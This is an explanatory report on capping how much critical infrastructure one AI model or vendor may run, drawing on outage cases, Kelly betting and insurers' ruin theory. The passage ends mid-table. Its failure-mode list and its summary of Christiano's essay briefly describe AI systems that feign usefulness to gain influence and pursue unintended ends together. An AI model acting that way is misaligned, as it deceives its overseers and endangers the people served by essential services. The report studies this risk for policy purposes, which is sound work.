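# Limiting the share of critical infrastructure that one AI model or vendor may run

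## How one AI model can become a risk to many services at once

Operators of power grids, hospitals, banks and other essential services increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them rent it from the same few companies. If many of a country's essential services come to run on one model, a single fault in it could stop them all at once. A government could limit this risk by capping the share of these services that any one model or vendor may run. Two older bodies of theory, on how to size bets and how to keep insurers solvent, might help it set the cap.

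In the United States, critical infrastructure means the systems, networks and assets whose loss would significantly damage national security, the economy, public health or safety. About 80 per cent of its owners and operators are private companies, according to OpenMined, a technology non-profit. Each company picks its own software, so nobody decides how much of the country's critical infrastructure ends up running on one model.

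In a hypothetical region, the grid operator, the hospital group and the bank all rent the same AI model from the same vendor, because it is the best one on sale. The grid operator uses it to balance supply against demand, the hospital group to sort incoming patients by urgency, and the bank to screen payments for fraud. One morning the vendor sends out a faulty update. Within the hour, the grid operator is balancing load by hand, the hospitals cannot rank the patients in their queues, and the bank is blocking wage payments. Each organisation had planned for a failure of its own, but had assumed that the other two would be working normally.

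### Terms

The deployment share (f) is the fraction of a sector's critical services, weighted by importance, that depends on one model or vendor. For example, the three operators could form a small sector in which the grid counts for 50 per cent of the importance, the hospitals for 30 per cent and the bank for 20 per cent. A model's deployment share is 100 per cent while all three depend on it, and falls to 70 per cent if the hospitals move to a rival. A bank depends on a model if it cannot clear payments without it, but not if it only uses the model to draft emails.

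A cap is an upper limit on a deployment share. Under a 50 per cent cap, the grid operator could keep the original model, but the bank would have to follow the hospitals to another vendor or find a way to clear payments without AI.

A common shock is one event, such as a bad update or a shared flaw, that makes many systems fail together. It produces correlated failure, meaning failures that happen together more often than chance would produce. Suppose that any one model fails on one day in a hundred. If the three operators use three different models that fail independently, all three are down together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If they share a model, all three are down together on one day in a hundred, which is three or four days a year. The average number of failed services per day is the same in both cases, but with a shared model the failures always fall on the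 same days.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, US Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that financial stability depends on most problems being confined to one institution, so that the others can absorb them. They argue that this condition fails when many AI agents run on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other companies build their products). In their calculations, the average loss in the worst cases never falls below a fixed level, however many agents join. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it establishes the pattern of the risk but not its size.

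Services can also fail together because one depends on another. A power cut, for example, may close a hospital whose own AI is working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilisational disaster, distinguishes this kind of spread from cases where several services share a weakness, and adds that correlation alone does not show that failure spread from one service to another. Limiting one model's share reduces the number of services that a common shock hits directly. It does not remove the dependencies between services, although fewer initial failures would leave less to spread.

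Ruin is a loss from which the system does not recover. A bank can recover from losing a tenth of its capital, but not from losing all of it, because it then has nothing left to earn with. Ruin is harder to define for a society. According to the same analysis, the consequences of a widespread failure depend on which functions stop, for how long, and what alternatives people have. The analysis does not treat even a very large failure as permanent without an explanation of why nobody could restore what was lost. A week without card payments is expensive and miserable, but it is not ruin. The strictest arguments for a cap work only if some failures would cause ruin.

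### Ways a shared model can fail everywhere at once

- In an outage, the vendor's servers, network or power supply fail and every customer loses the model at the same moment.
- In a bad update, the vendor sends out a new version that contains a fault, and the fault reaches all customers within hours.
- With an exploited flaw, attackers find one way to break or hijack the model, and the same method works against every organisation that runs it.
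- In a shared error of judgement, the model keeps running but misreads some unusual situation, and every copy misreads it in the same way.
- In a withdrawal, the vendor cuts off a customer or a country, or a government orders it to, and a model with nothing wrong with it is suddenly gone.
- In harmful behaviour common to all copies, the model acts towards ends that its operators did not intend, and because the copies have the same training they may do so together.

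Outages are the most familiar of these. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some users on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common but all three going down at once is unusual. Xinhua reported the companies' separate explanations in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour, although more errors followed. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that use the site. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause, and the overlap may have been chance. Even so, a hospital that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both.

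The best recent examples of bad updates come from ordinary software. Over about a week in November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical failures. Routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions appeared to be responsible, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The US government saw no sign that the failures were linked, but they show how widely one supplier's mistake can spread. Customers around the world lost email and workplace tools in Microsoft's outage, which the company attributed partly to a failed server upgrade. AI contributed indirectly to the wider pattern, because AI tools now find software vulnerabilities faster, companies rush to patch them, and the hurried patches cause new glitches.

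Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a common shock that arrives at random. An attacker, by contrast, can choose the target and the timing, and a model that everyone uses is an attractive target. The attack can be simple. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) pointed out that flooding a widely used AI service with traffic could disrupt any public infrastructure that relied on it.

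Errors of judgement are harder to notice, because nothing stops working. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises the possibility that content-monitoring systems built on similar models could converge on the same wrong view of what people may say. If they did, an operator who compared one system with the others would find that they agreed, and could be falsely reassured. Researchers have begun to measure how often separately built models make the same mistakes.

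The withdrawal of an AI model has little to do with engineering and might be permanent, whereas an outage usually ends within hours. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* describes a tension over the limits that AI developers place on the use of their models. Developers regard these limits as responsible management, while governments may see them as a weakness in their supply chain.

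### How much infrastructure depends on AI now

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper published in December by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Utilities use AI to balance load and detect odd behaviour on the grid, and transport systems use it to coordinate traffic and predict disruption, the trade publication HSToday reports in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*.

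Pendleton and his co-authors compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher this time. A model that fails at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility may cut off power or water. AI also depends on the infrastructure it would help run, because it needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator that relies on a model to restore power might be unable to do so if the model itself has no power. They also expect AI to displace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. Manual operation is the natural fallback when a model fails, but it is lost when the people who know how to do it leave.

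According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a few AI models, mostly from developers in the United States and China, underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, and together affect billions of users. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it, and so to several sectors at once.

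Finance has some of the clearest figures on how many firms share the same AI vendors. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 76 per cent of industry respondents used models from OpenAI, 57 per cent used Google's and 35 per cent used Anthropic's. These shares total far more than 100 per cent, so many firms already use more than one vendor. About 63 per cent built internal workflows on external foundation models. Firms also rely on the same few cloud companies for the computers that run the models, and the top three served more than 80 per cent of the industry.

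In Britain, the top three AI model providers accounted for 44 per cent of those that financial firms named, and the top three cloud providers for 73 per cent, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). That survey is two years old, and foundation models then made up only 17 per cent of AI uses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 per cent of the foundation model market, citing other sources.

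These figures count the firms that use a vendor for any purpose, or measure a vendor's share of a market, so none of them is a deployment share. The Cambridge survey gives a firm that summarises meetings with a model the same weight as one that approves loans with it, so the true deployment share of OpenAI's models in finance could be far below 76 per cent. Individual firms cannot work out the true share, because no firm can see a shared dependency from the inside, as *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) observes of British finance. The US government has no ready way to combine the information either. It does not formally recognise the AI sector as critical infrastructure, and ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* complains that the sector therefore lacks adequate mapping of its assets. A regulator who wanted to enforce a cap would first have to develop a way to measure deployment share.

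### Christiano's correlated automation failure

The worry is older than today's models. *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019 by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways advanced AI might go wrong without a sudden takeover by one malicious machine. In the first half, society drifts because AI is better at pursuing what people can measure than what they care about. The second half is about breakdown.

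"What Failure Looks Like" starts its argument from how AI systems are trained. Developers keep the systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because performing well is how it gains influence. Developers might therefore deploy some influence-seeking systems without knowing it. For a long time these systems would behave usefully, because doing so would gain them influence. Occasionally one would fail badly, and people would fix it. Meanwhile society would hand over more work to AI, until it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". At that point, influence-seeking systems might gain more from a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

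Christiano expected the trigger to be a period of strain, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems go wrong in response. Their failure makes conditions even less like those the other systems were trained on, so they fail too. This requires only heavy dependence on machines that become unreliable together in unfamiliar conditions, and could happen even if none of them sought influence.

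He wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely, and he did not offer the scenario as a forecast. In the discussion below the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid disaster. Carl Shulman, another researcher in that discussion, doubted that the long slide would last. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to make better-behaved AI and undo much of the damage.

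A cap on any one model's share would address only part of Christiano's concern. If five vendors each did a fifth of the work, the country would still be fully automated, and their models might fail together if their training methods produced the same bad tendencies. He had in mind a broader remedy, a large deliberate effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines, which he thought might be very expensive. He also expected the level of risk to be hard to determine, and feared that if people succeeded in fixing small failures, they would get no medium-sized ones to warn them. Six years later, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

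A government that wanted to cap deployment shares would first need a rule for setting the number. The candidates are the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet, and ruin theory, the mathematics insurers use to estimate their chance of going bankrupt. The government would also need to check whether the rule's assumptions hold for AI. Someone has to estimate how often a model will fail, and dividing the work among vendors helps only to the extent that their models fail independently. Finally, the government would have to decide whether the cap is worthwhile, since a bank that has to give up the best model loses a little in every ordinary year in exchange for smaller losses in a disaster that may never happen.

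## The Kelly criterion as a rule for deployment share

A gambler who can repeat a favourable bet still has to decide how much to stake each time. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published an answer in 1956. A government faces a similar decision about how much of its infrastructure to let one AI model run, because the model may bring benefits in most years and fail badly in a few.

### Kelly's repeated bet

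Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler whose private wire brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them. The wire is noisy, so some tips are wrong. Every bet pays even money, so a win doubles the stake and a loss takes all of it. Suppose 60 per cent of the tips are right.

If the gambler stakes all his money every time, he gets the highest possible average result, which is about $619 after ten bets if he starts with $100. But he has any money left only if all ten tips are right, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time.

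Kelly had the gambler stake a fixed fraction of his current money on each bet. If the fraction is 20 per cent, each win multiplies his money by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8, in any order. He will win about 60 of 100 bets, which turns $100 into about $749. With the same 60 wins, a 10 per cent stake leaves him with about $450, and a 40 per cent stake leaves him with $78, a loss even though the bet favours him. Miller (2025), in *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games*, works out the stake at which growth turns into decline, which for this bet is about 39 per cent.

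Kelly found the best stake by using logarithms. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by some factor, and logarithms turn the product of these factors into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm per bet approaches its expected value over many bets. Kelly's rule is to choose the stake that maximises this expected value, called the growth rate (G). For an even-money bet, that stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 20 per cent. Kelly showed that a gambler who follows the rule will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

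### The formula for a deployment share

When the Kelly criterion is applied to deployment share, the total value of a sector's services takes the place of the gambler's money, and the deployment share f takes the place of his stake. The yearly gain b is the gain per unit of exposed value in a year without failure. The loss fraction a is the fraction of exposed value lost when a common shock hits the model. The failure probability p is the chance of such a shock in any one year.

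In a good year the sector's value grows by a factor of 1 + bf. In a failure year it shrinks to 1 − af of what it was. Services that do not depend on the model neither gain nor lose, a simplification that leaves out other AI vendors. The growth rate is then the average of the two logarithms, weighted by how often each kind of year occurs:

G(f) = (1 − p) ln(1 + bf) + p ln(1 − af)

At the best share, a little more deployment adds exactly as much growth in good years as it takes away in failure years. Setting the slope of G to zero expresses this:

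(1 − p)b / (1 + bf) = pa / (1 − af)

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives:

(1 − p)b − (1 − p)abf = pa + pabf

The terms that contain f add up to abf, because 1 − p and p sum to one:

(1 − p)b − pa = abf

Dividing by ab gives the Kelly fraction:

f* = (1 − p)/a − p/b

G curves downwards everywhere, so this is a maximum. If the formula gives a negative number, the best share is zero, and if it gives more than one, the best share is 100 per cent. Kelly's coin is the special case in which a and b both equal one.

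Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, analyse a similar bet, with frequent small gains and rare large losses. The bet gains 15 per cent of the stake with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 95 per cent of it. They find a best stake of 0.667, which matches the formula.

### A worked example

Suppose the model adds 3 per cent a year to the value of the services that use it, and a common shock destroys 60 per cent of that value. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the figures are only illustrative.

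| Failure probability (p) | Best share (f*) | Growth rate at the best share | Growth rate at full deployment | Average gain at full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 2.01% | 2.01% | 2.37% |
| 2% | 97% | 1.07% | 1.06% | 1.74% |
| 3% | 62% | 0.39% | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 4% | 27% | 0.07% | −0.83% | 0.48% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | −1.77% | −0.15% |

The best share falls from 100 per cent at a failure probability of about 1.9 per cent to zero at about 4.8 per cent, dropping 35 percentage points for each extra percentage point of failure probability. Below 1.9 per cent, the Kelly criterion gives no reason for a cap. The best share is this sensitive because a model that earns only 3 per cent a year needs many good years to make up for one bad one, so a slight increase in how often bad years come can wipe out the profit.

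At a failure probability of 3 per cent a year, a failure occurs once in 33 years on average. Under full deployment, it destroys 60 per cent of the sector's value, and the sector needs 31 years without a failure to recover. This leaves little time for growth between failures, so the growth rate is only 0.12 per cent. At the Kelly fraction, a share of 62 per cent, a failure destroys 37 per cent of the value and recovery takes about 25 years. In a century with three failures, the sector grows by 48 per cent at the Kelly fraction and by 13 per cent under full deployment.

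In the row for 4 per cent, full deployment makes money on average, yet the sector shrinks. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) illustrates the same effect with a game in which a player has equal chances of gaining 50 per cent or losing 40 per cent. The average rises by 5 per cent a round. But one gain and one loss together multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so most players end up poorer, while a few lucky ones become rich enough to pull up the average. In the paper, an AI agent trained on the game with a standard learning method learned to bet in a way that lost money over time. According to the Kelly formula, the player should stake 25 per cent of their money each round.

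### Why many bettors stake only half

The growth curve is almost flat near its peak, so a small error in the share reduces growth only slightly. At a failure probability of 3 per cent, cutting the share from 62 to 50 per cent lowers the growth rate from 0.39 to 0.37 per cent. Doubling the distance from the peak roughly quadruples the loss in growth. Overshooting reduces growth more than undershooting does. A share 31 points above the Kelly fraction lowers the growth rate by 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.11 for a share 31 points below it.

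Because of this flatness, choosing a share below the Kelly fraction gives up relatively little growth. Many bettors stake a fixed part, often half, of what the formula recommends, a practice called fractional Kelly. In the example, half the Kelly fraction is a share of 31 per cent. Growth falls to 0.28 per cent, about 71 per cent of the maximum, while the damage from a failure halves, from 37 to 18.5 per cent of the total.

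Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with a 14 per cent edge, repeated 1,000 times from a starting sum of $1,000. The median final sum was $17,269 with full Kelly stakes and $8,043 with half stakes. The money grew more than a hundredfold in 166 of the full Kelly runs and one of the half Kelly runs. But 130 of the full Kelly runs failed to finish ahead, against 46 of the half Kelly runs, and the worst full Kelly run ended with $18.

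Deep losses are a normal part of full Kelly betting. In the example from Hsieh and Barmish, a bettor who stakes the recommended two-thirds of their wealth should expect to fall, at some point, 90 per cent below an earlier peak. Limiting that expected fall to 20 per cent would mean staking only about a tenth. A gambler may accept such losses for the sake of the final sum, but a country that loses most of the value of its power grid may be unable to continue, which is the kind of loss that ruin theory deals with.

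The other common reason for staking less than full Kelly is doubt about the odds. *Why fractional Kelly?* repeats a warning that full Kelly is right only for people who know their edge and can handle the swings, and that most people do neither. If a regulator believes the failure probability is 3 per cent and sets the cap at 62 per cent, but the probability is actually 4 per cent, the growth rate is slightly negative. Halving the cap to 31 per cent would keep the growth rate positive and close to its maximum. *Never Go Full Kelly* adds that a bettor whose counterparty may know more should move towards the counterparty's odds. An AI vendor probably knows more than a regulator about how its model fails, but it also has a reason to understate the risk.

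### Whether infrastructure meets Kelly's conditions

Kelly thought his theory might apply outside gambling wherever people can reinvest their profits and vary the amount they invest. He illustrated the need for reinvestment with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His gains add up without compounding, so he should put the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest average return.

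Many of the gains from AI look more like the weekly dollar. A hospital that sorts its patients faster saves roughly the same staff hours each year, and the saving does not grow unless the hospital invests it. The worked example uses a stronger assumption, that the model makes services 3 per cent more valuable every year on top of the year before. If neither gains nor losses compounded, full deployment would be best at any failure probability below 4.8 per cent, so the argument for a 62 per cent cap at a failure probability of 3 per cent would disappear. However, losses may compound even where gains do not, which would lower the best share. For example, a factory that closes for good during a long power cut cannot grow the following year.

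The Kelly rule also requires the bet to repeat, and when failures are rare its advantage can take a very long time to appear. At an annual failure probability of 3 per cent, there is a 40 per cent chance of no failure in 30 years, in which case full deployment does better. A country that kept its share at 62 per cent would be ahead of a fully deployed one in only about 58 per cent of cases after a century, and in about 85 per cent after a thousand years. Kelly is right that his gambler will eventually get ahead and stay ahead, but no government plans on this timescale, and no AI model will stay in service for more than a small fraction of it. Governments will instead repeat the general choice of how much to stake on the leading model of the day, and the odds may be different each time.

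The Kelly formula uses the same failure probability at every deployment share. This is reasonable for a routing error or a bad update, but not for attacks, because a widely used model is a more attractive target. If the failure probability rises with the share, the best share is lower than the formula gives.

A gambler can change the stake between bets, but a grid operator may need years to move to another vendor and may by then be unable to run the grid manually. The model's share can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. If the model runs 62 per cent of a sector, and that part grows by 3 per cent a year while the rest stands still, its share reaches about 69 per cent after ten years. Kelly's rule would then require someone to move services off the model to bring its share back down, even if it had worked perfectly for the whole decade.

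### Whether long-run growth is the right goal

Even if infrastructure met all these conditions, a government would need a reason to maximise the growth rate. Economists have argued about this goal since the 1960s, and Paul Samuelson was the best-known critic of Kelly's rule.

Samuelson (2011), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, the reprint of a 1971 paper, agrees that someone who follows the rule for long enough is virtually certain to end up richer than someone who does not, but denies that this makes the rule best. In standard economic theory, people choose between gambles by their expected utility, the average of a number that measures how much each outcome matters to them. Someone who cares a great deal about the unlikely outcomes, good or bad, can reasonably turn down a strategy that almost always wins. Kelly's rule maximises expected utility for people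 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Samuelson showed that for a large family of other utilities, the rule is never even a good approximation to the best strategy, however long the sequence. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, admits that someone who follows the rule will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he did not mind because he had his own tastes for risk.

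The cap depends heavily on the choice of utility function, even when the facts about the model are the same. With logarithmic utility, halving a country's wealth is exactly as bad as doubling it is good, and the best share in the worked example is 62 per cent at a failure probability of 3 per cent. A government whose utility was the square root of wealth, which gives more weight to large gains, would choose full deployment. One with the more cautious utility of minus one divided by wealth would choose 34 per cent.

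Kelly's defenders mostly accept Samuelson's objections. Ziemba calls the objections theoretically correct, but says nobody had claimed that the rule suits every utility function. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) also treats the dispute as being about how widely the rule applies. According to *Betting Around the Clock* (2026), Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, recognised that nothing beats Kelly's rule in the long run. But Ziemba quotes a passage in which Markowitz wrote that this does not oblige an investor with a finite life to follow it.

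Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) bring the two positions closer together in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, which studies investors who commit to one strategy over a very long horizon. Only those with logarithmic utility plan for the typical mix of good and bad years. Investors who are less averse to risk behave as if good years were more common than they are, and investors who are more averse behave as if bad years were. Each still picks a Kelly portfolio, but for distorted odds. The cautious government's share of 34 per cent, for instance, is what Kelly's formula gives for a failure probability of 3.8 per cent instead of 3. A regulator could therefore keep the formula and express extra caution by raising p, as long as it said so openly.

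Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the arguments for Kelly's rule are weak unless one already has something close to logarithmic utility. In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* he criticises the common defence that the rule gives the best typical result. His example is a bet on a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. A bettor who stakes half his money each time breaks even after 50 heads and 50 tails, so the bets gain him nothing on the typical path. But 51 heads would turn $100 into $400, and 49 would leave $25. These two results are almost equally likely and average $212.50. Demski sees no good reason to ignore that difference, as planning for the typical path does.

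He allows an exception for people who mainly want to be richer than their neighbours. They have a reason to use Kelly's strategy whatever their utility function, because any rival strategy can beat it at most half the time. He also still considers it a decent rule of thumb, because separate evidence suggests that people's utility is roughly logarithmic in money. A regulator would have to decide whether a society's utility should be too before it could derive a cap.

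### The risk-neutral view and ergodicity economics

A risk-neutral decision-maker cares only about the average outcome. At a failure probability of 3 per cent, full deployment triples the sector's value over a century on average, although a century with the typical three failures leaves it only 13 per cent larger. About two-thirds of that average comes from the fifth of centuries with at most one failure. A risk-neutral government would not count this against full deployment, because such centuries are possible and very good.

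Risk neutrality has a well-known difficulty, the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the game pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the average payout, so the average is infinite, but hardly anyone would give up all their savings to play. The same problem arises with repeated bets. A risk-neutral gambler offered a 51 per cent chance of doubling his money and a 49 per cent chance of losing it all will accept every time, yet after ten rounds the chance that he has anything left is about 0.1 per cent. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a version of this bet with the Earth as the stake, and Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing.

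In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility to resolve the St Petersburg paradox. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* describes Kelly's results as an elaboration of that work. The physicist Ole Peters thinks that Bernoulli found the right formula for the wrong reason. His approach, ergodicity economics, starts from the fact that for some processes, including wealth in a repeated bet, the average over many parallel copies differs from the average of one copy over time. Each person lives through only one possible future, so Peters holds that people should care about how fast their wealth grows along that single path. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* shows that this growth rate is mathematically identical to Bernoulli's expected logarithm. On this view the logarithm does not depend on taste, and the paper warns that people can abuse the freedom to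 choose a utility to justify reckless behaviour. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) argues that attention to the difference between the two averages would resolve many puzzles in economic theory.

Economists have resisted Peters's approach, among them Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. Expected utility theory ranks gambles, including one-off gambles, without requiring the average over time to equal the average across possible outcomes. Demski finds Peters's approach ad hoc. Peters averages the growth of wealth from one round to the next because wealth itself has no stable average over time, and Demski sees no proof that growth is the one correct thing to average.

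The theory has some experimental support. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* compared gambles that multiplied people's wealth with gambles that added to or subtracted from it. People behaved as if they had nearly logarithmic utility in the first case and nearly linear utility in the second, as the theory predicts. This is evidence of how people bet, but a risk-neutral critic could argue that they should bet differently.

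For infrastructure, the most useful part of this debate is the distinction between parallel and successive risks, which holds whoever is right about utility. Suppose a thousand hospitals each run AI with a 3 per cent chance of failure a year, and the failures are independent. About thirty fail every year, the country shares the cost, and the total grows by close to the average of 1.1 per cent. Someone with logarithmic utility and someone who is risk-neutral would both choose full deployment. If all thousand run the same model and fail together, the growth rate drops to 0.12 per cent. The risk-neutral person would still choose full deployment, but the person with logarithmic utility would choose less. Kelly's argument therefore supports a cap only to the extent that failures are correlated.

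### Kelly bets on civilisation

The blogger Scott Alexander's March 2023 essay "Kelly Bets on Civilization" applies Kelly's reasoning to dangerous technology. Alexander accepts that excessive caution about nuclear power and new housing has done great harm, and he calls technology in general a great bet. But a gambler who stakes everything on each of a long series of favourable coin tosses will almost certainly end up with nothing, and his high average winnings come entirely from the rare cases in which he wins every toss. Alexander argues that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking 100 per cent, and that nobody should make such a bet however good the odds look.

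In his case, both the share and the loss fraction in the formula equal one. A failure then leaves nothing, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no gain in the good years can make up for it. This conclusion depends on the loss being total. When a failure has a probability of 1 per cent and destroys 60 per cent of the exposed value, the best share under Kelly's formula is 100 per cent. When it destroys everything, with the same probability and yearly gain, the best share is 66 per cent. Alexander's rule against staking everything therefore applies to critical infrastructure only if a failure there could cause ruin.

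Some of his readers replied that society makes many small bets on AI rather than one large one, because companies build one system and see how it does before building another, so society can raise or lower its stake as it learns. Kelly's rule allows this, and a country could likewise raise its deployment share from 5 per cent to 10 and then to 20, stopping if something went wrong.

The reply works well for faults that appear early, while the share is still small. It works less well for a flaw that appears only in a war or some other rare emergency, because the model could pass every stage and reach 60 per cent of the sector before anyone found the flaw. Small contracts can also add up to one large bet if they are all for the same model.

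## Ruin theory and the largest loss a society can survive

The Kelly formula treats every loss short of a total one as recoverable. In the worked example, even a sector that has lost 37 per cent of its value keeps growing at its usual rate until it recovers. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) explicitly assumes that the gambler always keeps something back, so his wealth eventually recovers from every fall. A power grid might not recover from every loss, because the engineers and customers it needs for rebuilding could be gone. Ruin theory sets a threshold for such losses and calculates the chance of ever crossing it.

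### The survival limit

Let d be the greatest loss from which a sector can still recover, as a fraction of its total value. A common shock to a model with deployment share f costs the sector af. The sector survives if af is no greater than d, which gives the survival limit:

f ≤ d/a

Suppose that the sector can survive a loss of 15 per cent and that a shock destroys 60 per cent of the exposed value, as in the worked example. The limit is then 0.15/0.6, or 25 per cent. The Kelly fraction is 97 per cent at a failure probability of 2 per cent, 62 per cent at 3 per cent and 27 per cent at 4 per cent, so it falls below the limit only once the failure probability rises slightly above 4 per cent. A government that accepted both arguments would use the lower figure.

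The survival limit does not depend on the failure probability or the yearly gain, which helps a regulator who has some idea how bad a failure would be but no idea when to expect one. In *Awareness of crash risk improves Kelly strategies in simulated financial time series*, Gerlach, Kreuser and Sornette (2020) found that investors can also profit from this kind of partial knowledge. Their strategy used the likely size of a crash but not its timing, and it beat the standard Kelly strategy. However, they tested it on prices generated by their own model of bubbles, which suited the strategy.

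The regulator still needs values for d and a, and nobody has measured either. If a failure destroyed all the exposed value, the limit would be 15 per cent. The loss fraction can exceed one, because a power cut also closes shops and hospitals that never used the model. If each unit of exposed value lost caused the loss of another half unit elsewhere, the limit would be 10 per cent.

The limit also protects against only one failure at a time. At a share of 25 per cent, a failure in the first year takes the sector down to the threshold, and at a gain of 0.75 per cent a year it needs about 22 years to recover. If the failure probability is 3 per cent a year, the chance of a second failure in that time is almost one half. The share would have to be no more than 13 per cent for the sector to survive two failures in quick succession, and no more than about 9 per cent for it to survive three.

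### Small risks repeated every year

When any failure would cause a loss above the survival limit, the yearly chance of failure, p, is also the yearly chance of ruin. The chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A yearly chance of 3 per cent becomes about 60 per cent over 30 years and 95 per cent over a century. To keep the 30-year chance below 1 per cent, a country would need a yearly chance below about one in 3,000.

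*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) builds a theory of policy on this arithmetic. It describes ruin as an absorbing barrier, a point at which the process stops for good whatever its prospects were. People who survive a one-off risk of ruin will find the next one just as reasonable, and if they keep taking such risks, they will eventually be ruined with probability one. The paper concludes that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if that ruin were inevitable.

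The conclusion holds if the risk stays the same each time. If the risk started at 3 per cent a year and engineers halved it every year, the total chance of ruin would never reach 6 per cent. AI vendors replace their models often, and a new model may lack the old one's flaws or have worse ones, so nobody can assume that the risk will stay constant or that it will keep falling.

### An insurer's reserve and Lundberg's bound

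The standard model of how insurers go bankrupt bears the names of two Swedish mathematicians, Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér. The insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random times and in random sizes. If S(t) is the total of all claims up to time t, the reserve at that time is

U(t) = u + ct − S(t)

Ruin occurs when an insurer's reserve first falls below zero. Eventual ruin is certain unless premiums exceed average claims, as *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) notes. If they do, the reserve tends to grow, and the main danger is a run of large claims early on.

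Lundberg showed that the chance of ruin is at most exp(−Ru), where u is the insurer's initial reserve and R is a positive number that depends on the premiums and the claims. The proof uses a value of R for which the average of exp(−RU(t)), where U(t) is the reserve at time t, stays at its starting value of exp(−Ru). If the insurer is ruined, the reserve is negative, so exp(−RU(t)) exceeds 1. Because exp(−RU(t)) is never negative and keeps the same average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most exp(−Ru).

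*Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives R for claims that follow an exponential distribution, in which large claims are rare. If the average claim is m and λ claims arrive each year on average, R = (c − λm)/(mc). An insurer that expects one claim a year of £1 million on average and collects £1.2 million in premiums has an R of one-sixth per million pounds. With a reserve of £10 million, its chance of ruin is at most 19 per cent. Doubling the reserve squares this bound, so with £20 million the chance is at most 3.6 per cent.

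Suppose the insurer keeps its whole starting reserve u but only a fraction f of its business, so that premiums and claims both shrink in proportion. Its reserve at time t is now u + f(ct − S(t)). Dividing by f gives u/f + ct − S(t), which is the reserve the original insurer would have if it had started with u/f. The two reserves reach zero at the same moment, so the chance of ruin is at most exp(−Ru/f).

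Halving the share therefore squares the bound, which falls from 19 to 3.6 per cent in the example. Halving the share again lowers the bound to 0.13 per cent. If AI failures behaved like these claims, even a mild cap would make ruin much less likely.

### How well infrastructure fits the insurer's model

| Insurer | Infrastructure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
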